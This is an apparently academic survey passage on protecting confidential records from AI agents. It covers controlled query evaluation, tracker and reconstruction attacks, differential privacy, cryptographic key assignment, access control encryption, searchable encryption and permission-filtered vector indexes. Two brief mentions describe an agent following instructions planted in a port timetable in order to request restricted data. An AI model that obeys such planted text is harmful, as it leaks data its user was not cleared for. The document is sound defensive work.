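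The technique also deals with refusals that reveal hidden data. Sandhu and Jajodia, in *Polyinstantiation for Cover Stories*, describe a table of starships that contains a Secret entry named Enterprise. An unclassified user, who sees an empty table, tries to add a ship of the same name. If the database rejects the entry, the user learns that a hidden Enterprise exists. If it overwrites the hidden entry, the Secret data is lost. If it accepts the entry, two ships share a name, and users at different levels see different data. The SWORD project chose to forbid all further entries in the table once a Secret one existed, which Sandhu and Jajodia call serious denial of service.

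Their own solution is to prevent the collision, for example by reserving names that begin with A to E for unclassified ships, and to permit a second version only when a cleared user asks for a cover story. Blaustein and colleagues are less comfortable with multiple versions, because a database that has them can guarantee consistency only within one level, and sometimes no single version of a record has all the correct values.

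In the naval store, the Restricted version of the leave list could give a hull inspection in dry dock as the reason for the recall. An agent that believes this should hardly raise its estimate, which would stay near 40 percent. But an agent that knows ships usually enter dry dock with little fuel will notice that the story doesn't fit the fuel order. A cover story has to agree with everything else the reader knows. An agent that believes it may also act on it, for instance by telling a contractor to prepare the dock.

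### Checking answers against a list of secrets

*Controlled query evaluation* protects facts directly. *Refusal in Incomplete Databases*, by Biskup and Weibert, presents a version in which an administrator lists the sentences that a user must not be able to infer. The system keeps a log of what it assumes the user knows, which starts with general rules and grows with each answer. Before each answer, a program called the censor checks whether the log and the answer together would logically imply a listed secret.

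Suppose the secret is "the frigate sails this week", and the log contains the rule that a ship with full tanks and a recalled crew sails. The user asks whether the tanks are full, and the system says yes. The user then asks whether the crew has been recalled. A "yes" would complete the proof, so the censor refuses. If it refused only when the true answer was yes, a user who knew how the censor worked could read every refusal as a yes. The censor therefore has to refuse this question even when the true answer is no.

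A truthful "I don't know" can reveal information for the same reason. For incomplete databases, Biskup and Weibert's censor needs three additional kinds of refusal, and they prove that no safe censor under their assumptions can use fewer. The censor guarantees that, for every listed secret, there is a possible database in which the secret is not true and which would have given the user the same answers. Unlike noninterference, this guarantee allows that database to differ in the permitted facts as well as the secret.

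Whether the user learns about the tanks or the crew depends on which they ask about first. *Controlled Query Evaluation through Epistemic Dependencies* (2024) avoids such arbitrary choices between equally good censors. One safe approximation in the paper releases only what every optimal censor would release, which here is neither fact.

A system may also lie. Biskup and Bonatti, in *Confidentiality Policies and Their Enforcement for Controlled Query Evaluation*, treat lying, refusal and a mixture of the two in one framework. The advantage of a lie is that the user does not notice it. Biskup and Weibert prefer refusal for hospitals and military applications, where people need to rely on the answers they do get.

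The method has two weaknesses that matter for the naval store. First, the guarantee depends on the log. If the administrator leaves out the rule about tanks and crews, the censor finds no implication and answers both questions. Second, the guarantee only prevents the user from being certain that the frigate will leave port. The user could still be 73 percent sure, or even 99.9 percent sure.

### Trackers

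Some databases answer only questions about groups to hide individual values, but two group totals can reveal one person's value. Suppose a ship's office holds ten salaries that total 600,000. If the total for everyone except the captain is 545,000, the captain earns 55,000, even though each question covered at least nine people.

The obvious defence is to refuse questions about groups that are too small or too large. With ten people and a minimum of two, the database would answer only for groups of two to eight, which blocks both questions above. Denning, Denning and Schwartz, in *The Tracker*, showed in 1979 that this rarely helps. With n records and a minimum group size of k, the asker needs one group T, the *general tracker*, whose size lies between 2k and n − 2k. For any forbidden group C that is too small, the total q(C) is then

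q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − [q(T) + q(not T)].

In the ship's office, let T be the five people who work on deck, with a total of 310. The other five total 290, so the full total is 600. The captain works on deck, so "captain or deck" is also 310, while "captain or not deck" covers six people and totals 345. Adding these two totals counts the captain twice and everyone else once, so subtracting the full total leaves the captain's value, 310 + 345 − 600 = 55. All four questions cover five or six people, which the rule permits.

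The same T works for every other forbidden group. Denning and colleagues found that almost all databases have a general tracker, which is usually easy to find. A minimum query size above a quarter of the records would rule out general trackers, but they conclude that severe limits make a database useless for statistics without making it secure. The attack is still current. *SAFENLIDB* (2025) lists differences between totals among the threats to systems in which a language model turns plain-language questions into database queries.

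### Reconstruction from blurred answers

If exact totals reveal too much, the database might add small errors to them. Dinur and Nissim worked out how large the errors have to be in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (2003). In their model, each of n people has one secret bit, dᵢ, such as whether that person is on sick leave. A user can ask about any subset of people, and the database reports how many of them have a 1, with an error of at most E.

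If the database answers the question for every subset with an error of at most E, an attacker with unlimited computing power can recover all but at most 4E of the bits. The attacker searches for any list of bits c that agrees with every answer to within E. The search succeeds because the true list does. If c has 1 and the truth is 0 for m people, the true count for that subset is 0 and the count according to c is m. Both lie within E of the reported answer, so m is at most 2E. The same argument covers the people for whom c has 0 and the truth is 1, so c contains at most 4E mistakes. For a crew of 1,000 and errors of up to 10, the attacker gets at least 960 people right.

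The stronger theorem shows that if the errors are much smaller than √n, an attacker with an ordinary computer can recover nearly all of the bits in a reasonable time by asking about n(log n)² randomly chosen questions. A database that answers this many questions therefore needs errors on the order of √n or more. For a million people that is about 1,000, which most statisticians could tolerate, but for a crew of 1,000 it is about 32, which would hide the answer to a question about sick leave in the engine room.

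### Auditing the questions

A database can instead record each user's queries and deny any whose answer, combined with earlier answers, would reveal a secret. Here too, a denial can leak information. Suppose three officers earn 150 in total, and a user who knows this asks for the highest of the three salaries. An answer of 60 wouldn't reveal what any particular officer earns, but an answer of 50 would mean that all three earn 50. If the database denies the query only when the answer would reveal someone's salary, the denial itself reveals that all three earn 50.

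*Simulatable auditing* removes this leak. The auditor decides whether to answer a question using only that question and the earlier questions and answers, never the true answer. The user could have made the same decision, so a denial gives no new information. But the auditor has to deny the question about the highest salary to everyone who knows the total, even though the answer is almost always harmless. Auditing also depends on accurate records of who asked what. If two users each ask half of the questions and then share the answers, neither user's record shows a problem.

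### Outside knowledge and differential privacy

In 1977 Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn anything about an individual that they could not have learned without it. *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) proves that no useful database can guarantee this regardless of what outside knowledge people have. Suppose a woman's height is secret, but someone knows that she is two inches shorter than the national average. The published average then reveals her height, even if she was never in the survey.

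The general proof uses a similar trick. A useful release has to tell people something they could not have predicted. An attacker's outside knowledge could be the secret, encrypted with that unpredictable answer as the key. Neither the encrypted secret nor the release reveals the secret on its own, but anyone who has both can read it.

*Differential privacy* sets a more modest goal, which is that an individual's own record should make little difference to the output. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for all databases D and D′ that differ in one record and for every set O of possible outputs,

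Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ O].

With ε = 0, the probabilities must be equal, and the condition is noninterference for one record at a time. A larger ε allows them to differ. The output can multiply the odds that a record has one value rather than another by at most e^ε, whatever an observer knew beforehand. If ε is 0.5, this factor is about 1.65, so a suspicion of 10 percent can grow to at most about 15 percent. Dwork explains in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* that differential privacy arose for cases in which privacy is at risk even after an organisation has solved the problems of controlling access, flow and use.

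The usual procedure for totals adds random noise in proportion to the most that one record can change the total, divided by ε. If no salary is above 100 and ε is 0.5, the noise is typically about 280. That is nearly half of the ten officers' total of 600, which makes the answer too inaccurate to be useful, but only about 0.05 percent of a total of 600,000 for ten thousand sailors.

The values of ε for successive answers add up, so an administrator sets a total, the *privacy budget*, and the database stops answering when the budget runs out. If ten questions split a budget of 0.5 equally, each gets 0.05, and its answer has ten times the noise it would have if it used the whole budget. The budget defends against trackers and reconstruction attacks because it limits how much all the answers together can reveal.

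Differential privacy is much less suited to an agent that looks up individual records. If the officer asks whether the tanks have to be full by Thursday, a procedure with ε = 0.5 can guarantee a correct answer only 62 percent of the time, because the answer may depend only slightly on the one record containing the fact. Guaranteeing 99 percent takes an ε of about 4.6, which lets a single answer multiply the odds that the fact is true by 99. No value of ε makes the answer reliable without revealing much about the record, because the question is about that record alone.

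The guarantee also covers only one record at a time, and the sailing leaves traces in several. An observer who sees outputs that depend on the fuel order, the leave list and the timetable can raise their odds by up to the cube of the factor for one record, so with ε = 0.5 the suspicion of 10 percent could reach 33 percent. Differential privacy adds nothing when applied to the sailing order alone, because deleting that order does not change what the agent sees. *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (2026), a design for the shared memory of company agents, leaves inference across several retrievals to a future differential-privacy layer. Such a layer could protect statistics computed from the memory, but it would have to blur the individual records to limit what an agent can conclude from them.

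### What a widely read agent changes

An agent built on a language model breaks the closed-world assumption because the model has general knowledge about ships, ports and navies. It also breaks controlled query evaluation's assumption that the administrator knows what the asker knows. Nobody can list everything a language model contains, so nobody can write the first entries of the log. If the log is short, the censor will miss inferences that the model can make, but if it includes every rule of thumb about naval life, the censor will refuse most questions about the frigate. If the agent can search the web, it can also gain knowledge during the task that the log doesn't record.

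Biskup and Weibert's censor also requires a logic in which a program can always decide whether one set of sentences implies another. Agents read and write ordinary prose, for which no such procedure exists. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) states the resulting problem formally. An agent has authorised access to resources d₁ to dⱼ and combines them by some function f into a result r, and the system has to decide whether the user may have r. The function is a neural network whose behaviour nobody has specified, and the agent may choose the resources as it goes along. The paper calls the problem unsolved in the general case.

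Agents also remove a practical protection that the theorems don't cover, human fatigue. A reconstruction attack on a crew of 1,000 may take tens of thousands of questions. A clerk would not ask that many, but software can do so overnight unless the database limits the query rate. A log that tracks each user separately also fails when an agent runs in many sessions or shares notes with other agents.

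Noninterference, differential privacy and simulatable auditing's guarantee that denials leak no information still hold when the asker is an AI agent, because they do not depend on what the asker knows or how hard it works. But a store can satisfy all three and still let an agent infer the sailing from the fuel order and the leave list.

General knowledge does not supply the numbers in the naval calculation, though. Those depend on how often this frigate sails and how often its base fills tanks or cancels leave for other reasons. An agent that knows only that ships need fuel and crews might use ratios of 2 and 2 where the true ones are 6 and 4, and would get 31 percent instead of 73. Experiments are needed to show how well current models estimate such ratios. An agent that is allowed to read several years of old fuel orders, leave lists and port movements can count the weeks and calculate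 the ratios. An administrator who has to leave this week's fuel order at Restricted can still keep the old orders out of the agent's search.

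## Proofs about encryption with keys that follow the labels

Every rule so far relies on a program that checks each request and refuses the forbidden ones. If an outside company stores the records, that program runs on the company's machines, and an employee there can bypass it by copying the disk. The organisation can protect itself by encrypting each record before sending it to the company and giving out keys so that people and agents can decrypt only the records that their clearances dominate. *A Framework for the Cryptographic Enforcement of Information Flow Policies* (Alderman, Crampton and Farley, 2017) treats such storage as essentially public, meaning that anyone may fetch any encrypted record.

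### One key for each label

Akl and Taylor (1983), in *Cryptographic Solution to a Multilevel Security Problem*, gave every label its own key. In the simplest version, a person with a high clearance has to store the keys of all the labels below it. Akl and Taylor described a way to store fewer keys by computing lower keys from higher ones, which takes more computing time. Cryptographers now call such a system a *key assignment scheme*. Crampton (2018), in *Practical and Efficient Cryptographic Enforcement of Interval-Based Access Control Policies*, requires a scheme to be correct, meaning that each user can derive every key they are authorised to have, and secure, meaning that no group of users can derive a key that none of them is authorised to have.

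The Restricted level of the naval store has four labels, with the category sets {Supply, Personnel}, {Supply}, {Personnel} and the empty set. A holder of the key for both categories should be able to derive the other three keys. The Supply key and the Personnel key should each yield the key for the label with no categories, but neither should yield the other.

Akl and Taylor's scheme uses RSA arithmetic. The administrator picks a secret number K and a large modulus N whose prime factors nobody else knows, and makes every key a power of K modulo N. Raising a key to a power is easy, but taking a root modulo N is infeasible without the factors. Suppose the key for Supply and Personnel together is K, the key for Supply alone is K², the key for Personnel alone is K³ and the key for no category is K⁶. A Supply holder can cube her key to get K⁶, and a Personnel holder can square his. Neither can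 compute K alone, but together they can divide K³ by K² to get K, which opens everything at the Restricted level.

MacKinnon, Taylor and colleagues (1985) formulated a condition that rules out such joint attacks in *An Optimal Algorithm for Assigning Cryptographic Keys to Control Access*. In this example, the exponents 1, 10, 6 and 30 would be safe. The Supply holder can still compute K³⁰ by cubing K¹⁰, and the Personnel holder can compute it by raising K⁶ to the fifth power. But the lowest power the two can compute together is K², and getting K from that would take a square root. However, the exponents grow quickly with the number of labels.

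### Two parents and four published values

Later schemes use a *keyed hash*, a function F that takes a key and a text and returns a string that looks random to anyone without the key. It is cheap to compute, and nobody knows a feasible way to get from the output back to the key. For a chain of labels, the hash is all a scheme needs. The administrator picks a random key k_SP for both categories and sets

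k_S = F(k_SP, "Supply") and k_0 = F(k_S, "none").

A holder of k_SP can compute the other two keys in two steps, and a holder of k_0 cannot work back up.

The Personnel key k_P could be F(k_SP, "Personnel"), but its holder also needs k_0, the key for the label with no category. That label has two parents, with keys k_P and k_S. Hashing k_P gives a different string from hashing k_S, so a plain hash can derive k_0 from only one of the two keys.

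Atallah, Blanton and colleagues (2006), in *Dynamic and Efficient Key Management for Access Hierarchies*, solve this by publishing some extra data. The administrator picks all four keys at random and gives each label a random public tag t. For each step down from one label to the next, the administrator publishes the lower key, masked with a hash that only a holder of the higher key can compute:

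- both to Supply: k_S ⊕ F(k_SP, t_S)
- both to Personnel: k_P ⊕ F(k_SP, t_P)
- Supply to none: k_0 ⊕ F(k_S, t_0)
- Personnel to none: k_0 ⊕ F(k_P, t_0)

The sign ⊕ means bitwise exclusive-or, so (a ⊕ b) ⊕ b = a. Suppose k_0 is a very short key, 0110. If the Supply holder's mask is 1011, the published value is 1101, and if the Personnel holder's mask is 0011, the published value is 0101. Each holder applies ⊕ to their published value and their own mask and gets 0110.

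If a Supply holder and a Personnel holder pool their keys, they know k_S, k_P, k_0 and the four published values. They can unmask the first two values and learn F(k_SP, t_S) and F(k_SP, t_P). The key k_SP appears nowhere else, so they would have to recover it from two outputs of the hash, which a good keyed hash prevents.

The general proof replaces the hash outputs with truly random strings, one label at a time, starting from the top. Each replacement changes the attackers' chance of success by at most ε, the advantage that an efficient program can have in telling F from a random function. After the last replacement, nothing the attackers see depends on the key they want, so they can only guess. Apart from a factor equal to the number of labels, their chance of finding a key of ρ bits is therefore at most

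1/2^ρ + h·ε,

where h is the number of labels that dominate the target, including the target itself.

### What key indistinguishability promises

A scheme can keep attackers from recovering a key and still reveal half of its bits. The four-value scheme lets a Personnel holder test whether a suspected Supply key r is correct. She uses r to unmask the published value for the step from Supply to none, and r is correct if the result is k_0. The test does not give her the key, but it lets her tell the key from a random one, and the proofs for the ciphers that encrypt the records assume that an attacker cannot do this.

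*Key indistinguishability* is the stronger guarantee. The attacker may obtain the secrets of any labels that do not dominate the target, and then receives either the target's real key or a random string of the same length. A scheme has this property if no efficient attacker can tell which with a probability noticeably above one half. To achieve this, Atallah and colleagues give each label a secret from which the software computes one value for deriving lower keys and another for encrypting records. Only the first value can unlock the published data for the steps below a label, so the Personnel holder can no longer use that data to test a suspected record key.

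Freire, Paterson and Poettering (2012), in *Simple, Efficient and Strongly KI-Secure Hierarchical Key Assignment Schemes*, introduced a stronger version in which the attacker also receives the record keys of all the other labels, including those above the target. For example, an attacker who wants the Supply key may already hold the record key for both categories because an employee's laptop leaked it. According to Crampton, Farley and colleagues (2016), in *Cryptographic Enforcement of Information Flow Policies without Public Information via Tree Partitions*, a scheme with the weaker property also has the stronger one, with a security loss of at most a factor equal to the number of labels.

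### Keys held, published data and derivation steps

An administrator can avoid published data if some people hold more than one key. Crampton, Farley and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal Constructions for Chain-based Cryptographic Enforcement of Information Flow Policies*, divide the labels into separate chains and run a plain hash down each one. Their 2016 paper uses trees, in which a label may have several children but only one parent. At the Restricted level, the labels could be divided into the chain both–Supply–none and Personnel by itself. A tree can also include the step from both to Personnel, so only the step from Personnel to none is missing, and the Personnel holder receives k_0 separately.

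| Design | Keys held for both / Supply / Personnel / none | Published values | Most steps to a key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand out every key | 4 / 2 / 2 / 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Publish each step down | 1 / 1 / 1 / 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Also publish a shortcut from both to none | 1 / 1 / 1 / 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Two chains | 2 / 1 / 2 / 1 | 0 | 2 |
| One tree | 1 / 1 / 2 / 1 | 0 | 2 |

With chains, nobody needs more keys than the *width* of the label system, which is the size of the largest set of labels in which none dominates another. The width here is two. The total number of keys depends on how the labels are divided into chains. In an example with eight labels, the 2015 paper compares three divisions that require 20, 17 and 13 keys in total, and it gives an efficient algorithm for finding the best division. Trees usually need fewer keys in total, but the division into trees with the lowest total may not minimise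 the number each person holds, whereas a single division into chains can do both.

These savings matter less for an agent on a server than for the smartcards that Atallah and colleagues had in mind. With four levels and eight categories, there are 1,024 labels and 4,864 steps between neighbouring labels. Publishing a 16-byte value for each step takes about 78 kilobytes, and deriving a key takes at most 11 steps. The chain design would give the person with the highest clearance 210 keys, which is also very little data, but the administrator has to deliver those keys and any replacements secretly. Published values need no secrecy, though Crampton and colleagues point out that they must be authentic and available whenever someone derives a key.

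Key derivation also suits an agent that works for different people. If the officer is cleared for Restricted with Supply alone, the software that starts the session can derive the Supply key and give the agent's tools only that key. Text planted in the port timetable could then make the agent request the leave list, but the agent could not decrypt it.

### Taking a key back

Suppose a supply clerk leaves the navy. If all the Supply staff share one secret, the administrator has to issue a new one to everyone who remains. Atallah and colleagues instead give each person a private node above their label, with a published value for the step down to that label. When the clerk leaves, the administrator deletes her node, picks new tags for the Supply label and the label with no category, and republishes the values for the steps that lead to these two labels. The other staff keep their secrets, and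 their software derives the new keys.

The new keys protect only what the organisation encrypts with them. Alderman and colleagues assume that users may have saved their old keys, so the organisation needs to re-encrypt records already in the store. Otherwise the storage company has to refuse the clerk's requests, which again makes it responsible for enforcing access. Crampton considers encryption most useful for data that many people read and the owner rarely changes.

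Keys can also expire. *Provably-Secure Time-Bound Hierarchical Key Assignment Schemes* (Ateniese, De Santis and colleagues, 2010) studies keys that depend on both the label and the time period. To let each user read a continuous run of m periods, Crampton's scheme needs m(m − 1) published values and at most log₂ m steps, rounded up. For a year of single days, that is 132,860 values and nine steps. A clerk whose keys run to the end of March loses access to April's records without any action by the administrator, but if she is dismissed on 3 March, she can still read the rest of that month's records.

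### Access control encryption

A key assignment scheme does not limit what people write. An agent with the key for both categories can decrypt the leave list and post it in plain text on the port notice board. *Unconditionally Secure Access Control Encryption* (2023) notes that even the one-time pad, which no amount of computing power can break, does not prevent this.

In *Access Control Encryption*, Damgård, Haagh and Orlandi (2016) asked whether cryptography could also enforce the rule against writing down, and concluded that it could not do so alone, because a corrupt sender can always broadcast a message unencrypted. Digital signatures do not help, because a receiver colluding with the sender will ignore them. Their scheme therefore routes every message through a *sanitiser*, a machine that processes the message and publishes the result to everyone.

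An ordinary gateway could block forbidden messages if it knew the policy and every sender's identity, but outsourcing such a gateway would reveal much about an organisation's internal business. The sanitiser in access control encryption performs the same randomised operation on every message and learns only the message's arrival time and length.

In the version for a single label, the permitted senders share a secret number α. To send m, a sender encrypts α and m separately with a cipher that allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. The sanitiser also knows α. It picks a new random number s and computes, without decrypting anything, an encryption of

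m + s·(a − α),

where a is whatever number the sender put in place of α. A permitted sender uses a = α, so the second term vanishes and the receiver decrypts m. Suppose the arithmetic is modulo 101, α is 17, and a sender without permission tries 20 with the message 42. The receiver gets 42 + 3s modulo 101, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. It tells the receiver nothing, even if the two agreed on a code beforehand.

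To support several labels, the administrator runs one copy of the scheme per label. An agent that runs at Restricted with both categories gets the sender secrets for the two labels in the naval store that it may write to, and fills the other ten positions with random data. Messages therefore grow in proportion to the number of labels. With 1,024 labels and 32-byte numbers, even a one-word message would take about 130 kilobytes. Damgård and colleagues also give a construction whose messages grow much more slowly, but it relies on obfuscation, a technique for hiding how a program works while letting others run it.

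The messages stay confidential even if the sanitiser cooperates with people who have no right to read them. To prevent writing down, however, it must process every message correctly and keep its key from the senders and receivers it is meant to separate. A corrupt sanitiser could pass their messages on. Damgård and colleagues suggest spreading the trust by using a chain of sanitisers or having several parties do the computation jointly.

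The guarantee covers only the content of messages on that channel. Everyone can see that a message has appeared, so an agent could reveal whether the crew's leave has been cancelled by sending a message at noon only if it has. An agent with a web browser could bypass the sanitiser. Sender secrets are also a poor fit when the context label rises during a task. After reading the fuel order, the agent may no longer write to Public places, but its sender secret for Public would still work. The surrounding software has to hold the secrets and withdraw them as the label rises, or run the agent at a fixed label.

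### Attribute-based encryption

Some policies do not fit an ordering of labels. For example, a document might be meant for "supply officers at this base, or any harbour master". In *attribute-based encryption*, the sender can attach such a rule to the encrypted document, and a person's key opens it only if that person's attributes satisfy the rule. The method is public-key, so anyone can encrypt under a rule without holding a secret. In schemes based on a keyed hash, the data owner usually encrypts everything, but these schemes often need less computation.

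Revocation is difficult here too. According to *The Cloud we Share* (2020), its overhead in the usual solutions grows with the complexity of the policies. Attribute-based encryption also does not stop a malicious sender from writing data down to lower labels, since the sender can encrypt anything for anyone.

### Searching encrypted records

An agent needs to search the store as well as read it, but a server cannot search ordinary encrypted text. In *searchable symmetric encryption*, the owner uploads an encrypted index along with the records. To look up "frigate", the agent's software computes a token from the word and a secret key. The server uses the token to find the identifiers of the matching records in the index without seeing the word.

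*Searchable Symmetric Encryption* (Curtmola, Garay and colleagues, 2006) defines what a searchable encryption scheme should hide from a server that follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can. The server still sees which documents each search returns (the access pattern) and which searches were for the same word (the search pattern). Oblivious RAM, an older method, hides both, but for n documents the server's work grows with (log n)³, which is about 8,000 for a million documents. In the paper's schemes, the server does a constant amount of work for each document it returns.

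They also found that earlier definitions protected only users who chose all their searches in advance. An agent chooses its next search after reading the last result. Their first scheme has the same limitation. Their second is secure even when searches depend on earlier results, but it needs more communication and storage.

Cryptographers now state the guarantee with a *leakage function*, L. For a store S and a series of searches q, L(S, q) is the information the designer lets the server see. In a typical scheme, this includes the number and sizes of the records, the access pattern and the search pattern. The proof describes a program, the simulator, that receives only L(S, q) and produces a fake index and fake tokens. If no efficient server can tell the fakes from the real index and tokens, the server learns nothing from the real ones that it could not have worked out from L(S, q).

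The server therefore cannot tell two stores apart if L is the same for both. This guarantee resembles noninterference restricted to pairs of stores with equal leakage. Suppose a search for "frigate" returns four identifiers if the sailing order exists and three if it does not. The difference is part of L, so a scheme can reveal it to the server and still satisfy the theorem.

The definition also sets no limit on how much L may contain. Storing every record in plain text would satisfy it with L(S, q) = S, because the simulator could output the whole store. Whether a smaller leakage is harmless depends on what the server's operator already knows, which the theorem leaves out. If he knows that "frigate" is the only common word that occurs in exactly four documents, he can infer the word from a search with four results and learn which four encrypted records contain it. Several attacks on encrypted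 stores use such counts.

The proof limits what the server learns, but not what the people who search learn. If a Restricted agent's token searches the whole index, the results can reveal that a hidden record contains the search word, even though the agent cannot decrypt the record. Löken (2017) argues in *Searchable Encryption with Access Control* that strong confidentiality requires combining searchable encryption with access control. Alderman, Martin and Renwick (2017), in *Multi-level Access in Searchable Symmetric Encryption*, study schemes in which users can neither search nor learn about data above their access rights. All this work concerns keyword searches. Many agents instead search by comparing embeddings, which requires different encryption methods and separate proofs.

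### From secure keys to a secure store

Key indistinguishability concerns keys, but organisations want to protect records. Alderman, Crampton and Farley therefore consider an attacker who sees the whole encrypted store, has other users' keys, knows what some other records contain and can force certain changes of policy. This attacker should still learn nothing about a record that none of those keys may open. Combining a good key scheme with a good cipher can still fail this test, for instance if the file system leaks information about other keys when it writes a record. Their framework covers only reading, and it assumes that the storage company returns records correctly. It would not stop a dishonest company from sending the agent an outdated record, such as last month's fuel order.

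An attacker may not need a key if they can trick software that has one into using it. Waye, Buiras and colleagues (2017), in *Cryptographically Secure Information Flow Control on Key-Value Stores*, note that ordinary encryption proofs leave out much of what a real attacker can observe or provoke, such as how a server responds when a message fails to decrypt. In their programming language, Clio, only a trusted runtime system holds the secret keys. It uses each value's label to choose a key, encrypts the value before storing it, and raises the program's current label when the program reads something more sensitive. Their confidentiality proof holds even if the attacker writes the programs and can read and alter the store.

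An agent that follows planted instructions is in much the same position as the hostile programs in that proof, so a runtime like Clio's could stop it from breaking the rule against writing down. The proof assumes that nobody has tampered with the runtime. The runtime holds the decrypted records in memory, so anyone who takes over the machine it runs on can read them without breaking any encryption.

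## Experiments on searchable indexes shared between security levels

Encryption protects records from people who have the disks but not the keys, but a search server usually needs to hold the index unencrypted in memory. One index often covers records of every security level, so software has to keep forbidden records out of the results. Most experiments on this problem measure a design's speed and how many permitted records it misses. Fewer measure what a user can learn about hidden records from how the system responds.

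### Results lost to post-filtering

Suppose the naval agent asks when the frigate sails, and a post-filtering search fetches only the nearest record, the sailing order. The filter removes it, so the agent gets nothing, although the fuel order would have helped. The agent can also infer from the empty answer that a hidden record matches its question better than the three it may read.

The loss is easier to measure in a larger store. For example, an agent might want ten results from a store of 100,000 records, of which it is allowed to read a random 5 percent.

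| Records fetched before filtering | Permitted records among them, on average | Searches that return fewer than ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | Practically all |
| 200 | 10 | 45 percent |
| 400 | 20 | Under 1 percent |

With ten records fetched, 60 percent of searches return nothing at all, since 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.60.

*Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra, 2026) defines the *inflation factor* as the number of records in an index divided by the number that a role may read. Here it is 20, so a search has to consider about 20 times as many candidates to make up for the forbidden ones. A role is a job function, such as physician or billing clerk, to which an administrator grants permissions. Most of these experiments use roles where this reference uses clearances, but the two work the same way in an index because each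 determines a set of permitted records.

Permitted records are rarely scattered at random. Secret records about the frigate resemble each other, so the 400 records nearest to a question about the frigate may all be Secret. *VADER* (2026), which presents a method for deciding how far a filtered search should go, measured this effect. With 1 percent of the records permitted, the search had to examine up to 30 times as many records to reach the same *recall* (the share of the true nearest permitted records that a search finds), depending only on where the permitted records lay relative to the query.

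A database can also resume the search until it finds ten permitted records. This fills the list, but an approximate search doesn't visit records in exact order of distance, so *VADER* warns that the search can stop before reaching nearer permitted records.

### Pre-filtering and graph indexes

In the simplest form of pre-filtering, software compares the query with every permitted record and returns the closest. The results are exact, but the search time grows in proportion to the number of permitted records. In tests by Han and colleagues, this scan was faster for groups of up to roughly 3,000 records. It is far too slow for an agent that searches many times in one task and has clearance for five million records.

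Large stores therefore use approximate indexes, often a type of graph called HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world). Each record is a point linked to a few dozen others, and the points are arranged in layers. The top layer has few points and long links, and the bottom layer has every point and short links. A search starts in the top layer, moves to whichever linked point is closest to the query until no link leads closer, and then drops down a layer. At the bottom, it keeps a queue of the best candidates so far, perhaps 100 for ten results. It repeatedly follows the links of the nearest unexplored candidate and stops when further steps no longer improve the queue. The whole search examines a few thousand records out of millions.

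If this walk follows only links to permitted records, it soon runs out of links. With 32 links per point and 1 percent of the records permitted, an average point has only 0.3 permitted neighbours. *RACORN* (2026) tested ACORN-1, a method that looks past forbidden neighbours for permitted ones, on three collections of between one million and 100 million vectors. When 1 percent of the records were permitted, between 2.4 and 10.5 percent of searches returned fewer than the 100 results requested. When 0.1 percent were permitted, every search returned too few, and recall was close to zero. An ordinary HNSW search that walked through forbidden records kept its recall, but its response time rose to hundreds of milliseconds.

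*Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases* (2026) also found that recall fell when few records passed the filter, whether the software filtered before or after searching. The faster method depends on the share of records permitted. *An In-Depth Study of Filter-Agnostic Vector Search on a PostgreSQL Database System* (2026) found that, in this widely used open-source database, methods that check permission before computing distances did better when few records passed, and methods that walk the graph first did better when many did. A shared graph therefore works worst for an agent with a low clearance in a mostly Secret store, while the filter has little effect for an agent cleared for nearly everything.

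Pre-filtering can otherwise guarantee noninterference, but it also loses that guarantee on a shared graph, because hidden records help determine the links. Han and colleagues note that removing one role's records from a global graph can disconnect parts of it. Adding or deleting the sailing order could therefore change which permitted records an agent finds, even if the filter works correctly.

### Separate indexes and shared partitions

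An index that contains only the records a role may read needs no filter. Han and colleagues fitted a formula for search time on their own machine. For vectors of 128 numbers, it is

time = 0.0821 log₂ n + 0.1159 e + 2.3110,

where n is the number of records in the index and e the length of the queue. Take an index of a million records of which a role may read 5 percent. The inflation factor lengthens a queue of 100 to 2,000, and the formula gives 236. For a separate index of the 50,000 permitted records, where the queue can stay at 100, it gives 15. Nearly all of the difference comes from the queue, so the size of the index hardly matters.

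Separate indexes for each role take more storage, because each record is copied into the index of every role that may read it. In the three datasets that Han and colleagues used, one index per role would have held between 5.3 and 15.1 times as many vectors as the original data. In a similar comparison in *Curator* (2026), a design for searches with few permitted records, one index per label was fastest but used too much memory. Security levels without categories need less extra storage. If 60 percent of a store is Public, 30 percent Restricted and 10 percent Secret, the three indexes hold 60, 90 and 100 percent of the store, or 2.5 times its size altogether.

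An administrator can avoid copies by building one index per security label and having the agent search the index for every label its clearance dominates. The naval agent would search eight small indexes and merge the results. This works when there are few labels, such as the 21 in Sandhu's military lattice, but a store that used all 1,024 possible labels could require 1,024 searches for one question.

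HoneyBee, a system from 2025, looks for a compromise between one shared index and one index per role within a memory budget. It starts with one index over all the records, then repeatedly takes the largest partition and moves some roles into a new one, copying the records that both sides need. All of a role's records stay together in one partition. Its developers tested it in PostgreSQL on a million Wikipedia passages, with 1,000 simulated users and 100 roles. They compared it with *row-level security*, a database feature that attaches an access policy to a table and filters out the rows a user may not see. In a tree-shaped organisation, where users could read 3.6 percent of the passages on average, HoneyBee was 6 times as fast as row-level security at a recall of 95 percent, with 1.4 times the memory. One index per role took 3.5 times the memory.

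The speedup depends on the permissions. When the developers assigned them at random, using 1.9 times the memory made searches only 1.3 times as fast. When users held up to nine roles and could read 28.5 percent of the passages, row-level security was about as fast as one index per role. Clearances nest much like the tree, since a higher one includes everything a lower one allows, but a high clearance covers far more than 3.6 percent of a store.

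Han and colleagues divide the data more finely, into blocks of records that exactly the same roles may read. Their software can copy one block into another if all of the second block's roles may read the first, which uses extra storage but adds no forbidden records. It can also merge two blocks, which uses no extra storage but leaves some roles with an *impure* index, one that contains records they may not read. The software builds no graph for small blocks, because a plain scan is faster.

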